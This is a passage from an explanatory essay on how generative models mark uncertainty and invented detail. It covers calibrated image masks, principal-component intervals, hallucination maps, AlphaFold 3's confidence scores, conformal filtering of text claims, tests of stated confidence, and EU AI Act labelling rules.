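The second term allows for the worst possible error on the new image. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, this term is 0.03, so the largest errors on the calibration images must average about 0.07 or less. The largest error in the trusted region of a new image is then guaranteed to be at most 0.1 on average, so one image in ten could have an error of 1 there if the other nine had none.

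If some calibration images were also in the model's training data, its errors on them may be misleadingly small. Adame and colleagues prove a limit on how much such leaks can loosen the bound on the average error. With 49 new images and 50 leaked ones, the bound doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Leaks are hard to rule out for models trained on much of the internet.

Variation at single pixels can also be misleading. If every sample shows the edge of a roof but places it a pixel or two differently, the pixels along the edge vary a great deal, even though the samples all show the same roof. Adame and colleagues therefore measure variation across nearby pixels. They average the squared brightness over those pixels and all the samples, then subtract the square of the average brightness.

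As a side effect, the measure partly reflects detail as well as uncertainty, so sharp edges can look uncertain. For example, if two neighbouring pixels are 0 and 10 in every sample, the average of their squares is 50 and the square of their average is 25, so the measure gives 25 even though the samples agree completely. Adame and colleagues blur the finished map to reduce the emphasis on borders.

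Adame and colleagues tested the method on a model that enlarges photographs, using a collection of 4K images. The measured error stayed just below the requested level. When people had marked the differences between the restored and true images, the calibrated masks marked large areas as untrustworthy, and the researchers report that all of these areas in their examples did differ noticeably from the truth. Comparing blurred colours instead of single pixels increased the area marked as trustworthy, partly because the guarantee is weaker. It covers only the blurred colours, and a small false detail can vanish in a blur 64 pixels wide.

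*What's Behind the Mask*, a 2022 paper, states a probabilistic guarantee for its masks, although Adame and colleagues write that the only earlier mask method they knew of had none. The guarantee is that, with high probability, the difference from the true image outside the masked area stays below a limit the user chooses. For someone with a single image, this is easier to interpret than a limit on an average.

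Calibration corrects a mask's threshold, but not a bad ranking of pixels. Some models, like the U-Net that Iagaru and colleagues tested, repeat the same mistake on every run, so an invented cyst can look as trustworthy as the best-measured part of the scan. Calibration will lower the threshold because some pixels that barely change between runs are wrong, but the mask will then exclude many correct pixels before it excludes the cyst.

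### Pixels that vary together

A mask also treats pixels separately, so it hides some of what the evidence determines. In the earlier example of two independent pixels with a prior variance of 4, a reading of 5 for their average left each pixel between 2.2 and 7.8 with 95% probability. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changes these intervals. They allow the picture (7.5, 7.5), although its average of 7.5 is practically incompatible with the reading. The user needs to know that if one pixel is brighter than 5, the other is darker than 5 by almost the same amount.

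Belhasin, Romano and colleagues (2023), in *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems*, put the intervals on patterns of pixels instead:

1. Generate many restorations of the same image and compute their average.
2. Find the principal components, which are the perpendicular patterns that account for most of the differences between the restorations.
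3. Give each pattern an interval that covers most of the restorations.
4. Widen or narrow the intervals with calibration images until they reach the stated coverage.

For the two pixels, the patterns are "both brighten together" and "one brightens as the other darkens". The interval for the average runs from about 4.8 to 5.2, and the interval for half the difference runs from −2.8 to 2.8. Together they give a region with about a seventh of the area of the one built from separate pixels. Belhasin and colleagues tested patches of 8 by 8 pixels and compared a measure of the typical interval width with that of two earlier pixel-by-pixel methods. They report that it was about 10 times smaller for enlarging photographs and filling in gaps, and about 100 times smaller for adding colour.

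The guarantee covers a weighted share of the patterns, so at 90% some intervals can still miss the truth. The patterns are also straight lines through the average image. If a photograph could show a 3 or an 8, the main pattern darkens and lightens the strokes on the left, and its interval includes all the grey blends between the two digits, which the evidence rules out. Belhasin and colleagues acknowledge that patterns are harder to communicate than pixels, and offer a version that uses only a few patterns.

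### Maps of where the prior takes over

Variation between samples measures uncertainty without showing its source. Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, map the source directly. They use Fisher information, which measures how sharply a probability falls when one moves away from the best answer. A sharp fall in the likelihood means that the data hold the answer in place, and a sharp fall in the prior means that the prior does. Their score for each pixel is

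prior information − data information,

so a positive score marks a pixel where the prior dominates.

Sampson and Melchior tested this on images of galaxies, using a diffusion model trained on about 600,000 examples. When they deleted the right half of one image and had the model fill it in, the map correctly showed that the prior dominated most of that half. But the score was weakest near the centre of the galaxy and strongest in the outskirts. They suggest that this is because the training galaxies were mostly small, so the prior strongly favoured dark outskirts but left the centre much less certain. A user who looked for the highest scores would therefore worry more about empty sky than about the centre, where the model's output was least constrained.

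The map has a more serious weakness with correlated pixels. To save computing time, Sampson and Melchior keep only the diagonal of the information matrix, which describes each pixel as if the others were known. They argue that the remaining entries are usually small in images. For the two-pixel sensor they are not:

| | Data information | Prior information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | 25 | 0.25 | −24.75 |
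| Right pixel | 25 | 0.25 | −24.75 |
| Both brighten together | 50 | 0.25 | −49.75 |
| One brightens, the other darkens | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The map would show only the first two rows, but the problem is in the last. On the map, the data appear to dominate both pixels by a factor of a hundred, yet the reading has narrowed each pixel's standard deviation only from 2 to 1.4.

*Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) makes the same point in general. The diagonal is useful for display, but what the data can identify depends on the full matrix and its patterns. For each pattern, the paper divides the information from the data by the information from the prior. The ratio here is 200 for the average and 0 for the difference. It would also have been 0 throughout the missing half of the galaxy, however vague or confident the prior was.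 Computing the full matrix is impractical for large images, so the per-pixel map is still useful as a warning, but a negative score does not prove that a pixel was measured.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other molecules, uses such marks. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most stretches of the chain fold into a stable shape. Others, called intrinsically disordered regions, keep changing shape, so they have no single structure to predict.

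AlphaFold 2 gave one answer for each protein. AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model to generate many candidates, and this sometimes produces neat, compact structures for disordered regions. Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, describes how its developers dealt with the problem:

1. They added training examples predicted by an earlier model, which drew disordered regions as long, loose loops. The developers reported that this "greatly reduced the hallucination behaviour", but it did not end it.
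2. They trained a separate part of the network, the confidence head, to predict how far a candidate differs from structures measured in the laboratory.
3. They ranked the candidates by combining these predictions with rules from chemistry. One rule penalises overlapping atoms. Another favours candidates with more of the protein exposed to the surrounding liquid, since disordered regions tend to be exposed.
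4. They gave the chosen structure a local score, called pLDDT, that predicts how accurate the surroundings of each atom are.

The developers also tested the marks. On proteins that the generative part had not been trained on, low pLDDT scores picked out disordered regions. The ranking selected more accurate structures when the system had more candidates to choose from.

A pLDDT score predicts accuracy, but it is not the probability that an atom is in the right place, and it has no conformal guarantee. A low score can mean either that the region has a stable shape the model failed to find or that it has no stable shape. A biologist would need other knowledge about the protein to tell which is true, and so whether to repeat the measurement or stop looking for a single shape.

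Rathkopf calls an output a hallucination if it misrepresents its target under the usual reading of such outputs, nobody intended the distortion, and the model produced the distortion rather than copying it from its data. By this definition, a false fold is still a hallucination even with a low score beside it. Under the three-part definition of faithfulness, a low score can make a false fold a disclosed guess, provided the sequence does not determine the shape and users know how to read the score.

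### When flagged outputs support sound conclusions

Rathkopf uses AlphaFold 3 to argue that scientists can draw reliable conclusions from a model that continues to produce false outputs. Rathkopf first claims that no generative model of complex data can avoid some false outputs. For example, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, far more than any training set can cover, so the model has to extrapolate where its data provide little information. Engineers also can't trace a false output to one faulty component and repair it. Rathkopf concludes that scientists have to judge the reliability of the whole workflow, which includes the model and the steps that filter its outputs or qualify how people interpret them.

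Those steps work only because scientists already know a lot about the subject. For example, the rule favouring exposed structures depends on knowing how disordered regions behave. Rathkopf accepts that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow where scientists lack comparable knowledge.

A second case, the weather model SEEDS, does not score each part of its output. It starts from a few conventional forecasts and generates hundreds more, typically 512 in all. Its developers could not rule out physically impossible forecasts, such as one that combines a temperature and an air pressure that can't occur together. But one bad forecast among 512 hardly affects the estimated chance of rain, if bad forecasts are rare and don't share the same error. Even so, rain in 30 of 100 generated forecasts does not by itself mean a 30% chance of rain. The developers corrected for known biases and compared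 the resulting probabilities with past weather data they had held back. Likewise, if a model generates samples from a blurred photograph of a digit, the share that show an 8 describes only the model until someone checks it against real digits.

Rathkopf argues that experiments are hard to separate from a model's suggestions, because scientists decide what to test, and what to build on, partly by how reliable they think the suggestions are. This is a reply to the objection that experiments establish the findings and a model only suggests what to test. The reply is fair for AlphaFold 3, because a laboratory can't measure every protein and the scores help decide which ones to measure. It also shows why good past results support future use only if the new cases resemble the old ones in the ways that matter, a condition that conformal prediction also depends on.

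Rathkopf's standard is weaker than disclosure in one respect. The argument relies on a theory of knowledge in which a user can gain knowledge from a reliable workflow without knowing that it is reliable. A workflow that silently discarded bad candidates could therefore meet the standard. The three-part definition also requires that users can tell which of the remaining parts are guesses.

### Removing or labelling claims in a text

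Conformal prediction can be applied to text by splitting an answer into separate claims. Suppose a developer has 99 questions and a source document for each:

1. Have the model answer each question, split the answers into claims, and give every claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. One possible score is the share of repeated answers that contain the same claim.
2. Have people mark the claims that the document does not support.
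3. Record the highest confidence score of any unsupported claim in each answer, or 0 if there is none.
4. Take the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.8.
5. In a new answer, delete every claim that scores 0.8 or less.

By the same argument about ranks, on average at least 90% of new answers will contain no unsupported claims after the deletions. Suppose an answer about a composer claims that she was Italian (0.95), that she wrote operas (0.85) and that she was born on 14 May (0.4). The program deletes the birthday and keeps the other two claims. If the task allows guesses, the program can instead keep the birthday and label it "unconfirmed", and the same guarantee then applies to the unlabelled claims.

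If the people in step 2 compared claims with the document, the guarantee concerns faithfulness to the document, and if they looked up the facts, it concerns truth. Their disagreements also affect the guarantee, and annotators disagreed considerably when they judged captions. A poor confidence score raises the threshold until the program deletes almost everything, and an empty answer always satisfies the guarantee.

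Claims can depend on one another just as pixels do. Suppose an answer states that a composer was born in 1848 and that she was 30 in 1878, and marks each claim as 60% likely. Either both claims are right or both are wrong, so the chance that both are right is 60%, but a reader who treats them as independent will calculate 36%. Deleting only the birth year would not withhold it, because the reader can work it out from her age in 1878.

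### Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. To calibrate the words, a developer can collect a few thousand answers that begin with "probably" and count how many are right. If 55% are right, "about as likely as not" would be more accurate. The developer has to repeat the check for different kinds of question, since a model's "probably" answers may be right 90% of the time about geography and 20% of the time about obscure composers.

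Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II*, tested what models do when they lack an answer and how well calibrated their stated confidence is. They wrote 3,000 questions, divided equally among things that don't exist, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document. They sorted the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, correct unhedged answers, and wrong unhedged answers. They then asked the model separately for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

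This gives three scores. The first is the share of replies in which the model abstained or hedged, the second is the share without an unhedged wrong answer, and the third measures how well confidence tracked correctness among the unhedged answers. Suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 questions, hedges on 10, and answers the other 30 without hedging, 5 correctly and 25 incorrectly. Its first two scores are 0.70 and 0.75.

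Across the 14 models in the main analysis, the combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. Reading ability can't explain this gap, because nearly all the models did almost perfectly when a document contained the answer. Models that declined to answer more often did not reliably have better calibrated confidence when they answered, although 14 models are too few to settle whether the two are related. A developer therefore can't assume that a cautious model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

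A model that never answered anything would get perfect marks on the first two scores, because the researchers chose only questions the model was unlikely to know. The good results on documents make this less of a concern for the models tested. The researchers also excluded replies that used a reasoning mode, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

This test counts both hedging and abstention as restraint, but hedging can give users more information. If a report states how much revenue grew but not why, a model that declines to answer withholds the growth figure along with the cause. A better reply gives the figure plainly and marks only the cause as a guess.

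### What readers do with the marks

In the lesion example, a mark kept the doctor's estimate at 10% instead of 0.6%, assuming the doctor noticed and understood it. If half of all doctors overlooked the mark, their estimates would still fall to 0.6%, however well calibrated the mark was.

Readers can't make up for a missing or misleading mark by examining the output more closely. The two experts who tried to tell HalluGen's fakes from ordinary brain reconstructions did no better than chance.

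Much less is known about how people use marks than about how to compute them. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, treat a reply as the product of three uncertain steps: someone words a question, the model generates text, and a person or another program interprets it. They point out that research on measuring uncertainty has not yet considered how uncertainty from the first two steps carries over into the reader's judgment. Suppose the claims a model marks "probably" are right 70% of the time. If one reader takes the word to mean 55% and another 95%, both will misjudge how reliable those claims are, even though the model is calibrated.

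For images, designers have largely chosen the marks they find intuitive. Adame and colleagues prefer masks because they think users would struggle to understand an interval for every pixel. A mask is simpler, but it reduces a range of probabilities to "trusted" and "not trusted", and a user may take "trusted" to mean "measured". An experiment could test this by giving people the same outputs with different marks and recording the decisions they make. Asking people whether they like the marks would not be enough, because they could like a reassuring mask that leads them to accept invented details.

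### Labels on whole files

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires a different kind of disclosure. Companies that supply generative systems must put detectable, machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text these systems produce. The rules have applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Amendments passed earlier that year gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case.

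Organisations that use these systems professionally have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes, which are realistic generated or altered content that would falsely appear authentic. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor is responsible for it. A discreet notice is enough for deepfakes in plainly artistic or fictional works.

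All these labels concern where a file came from. In its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), the Commission says the marks should let people distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content. A photograph with one generated figure therefore carries the same kind of mark as an entirely generated picture. Suppliers don't have to record which changes the system made.

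The European Commission also exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the input. Its examples show how little the marking rule has to do with the amount of invention:

| What the AI system does | What it may invent | Mark required? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a black-and-white photograph into a colour one | Every colour | No |
| Fills in pixels to fit a wider screen | The edges of the scene | No |
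| Reconstructs a scan inside a medical device | Whatever the scanner did not measure | No |
| Adds a person to a photograph in a way that changes its meaning | One figure | Yes |
| Summarises a report | Possibly nothing | Yes |

Image captions are also exempt, so a system can caption a photograph of an unidentified beach "Thailand" without any mark. The law is meant to prevent deception about where content comes from, and hospitals have other rules for their scanners, so none of this is a failure by the law's own standard. But the presence or absence of a mark doesn't show whether a file is faithful to its evidence or full of invented detail.

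The same holds for text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark the text its Claude models write. A mark on a summary of the revenue report would show that a machine wrote it, but would not distinguish the 20% growth from the guess about strong demand.

Whole-file marks should be harder to remove than shading or hedges, because the Commission requires them to withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. Anyone can crop the shaded key off a scan or drop the word "possibly" when quoting a summary. A supplier could combine both kinds of marking by storing a map of the invented regions in the file's metadata, next to the mark of origin. But metadata is easy to strip, and the map would help only people whose software displays it.
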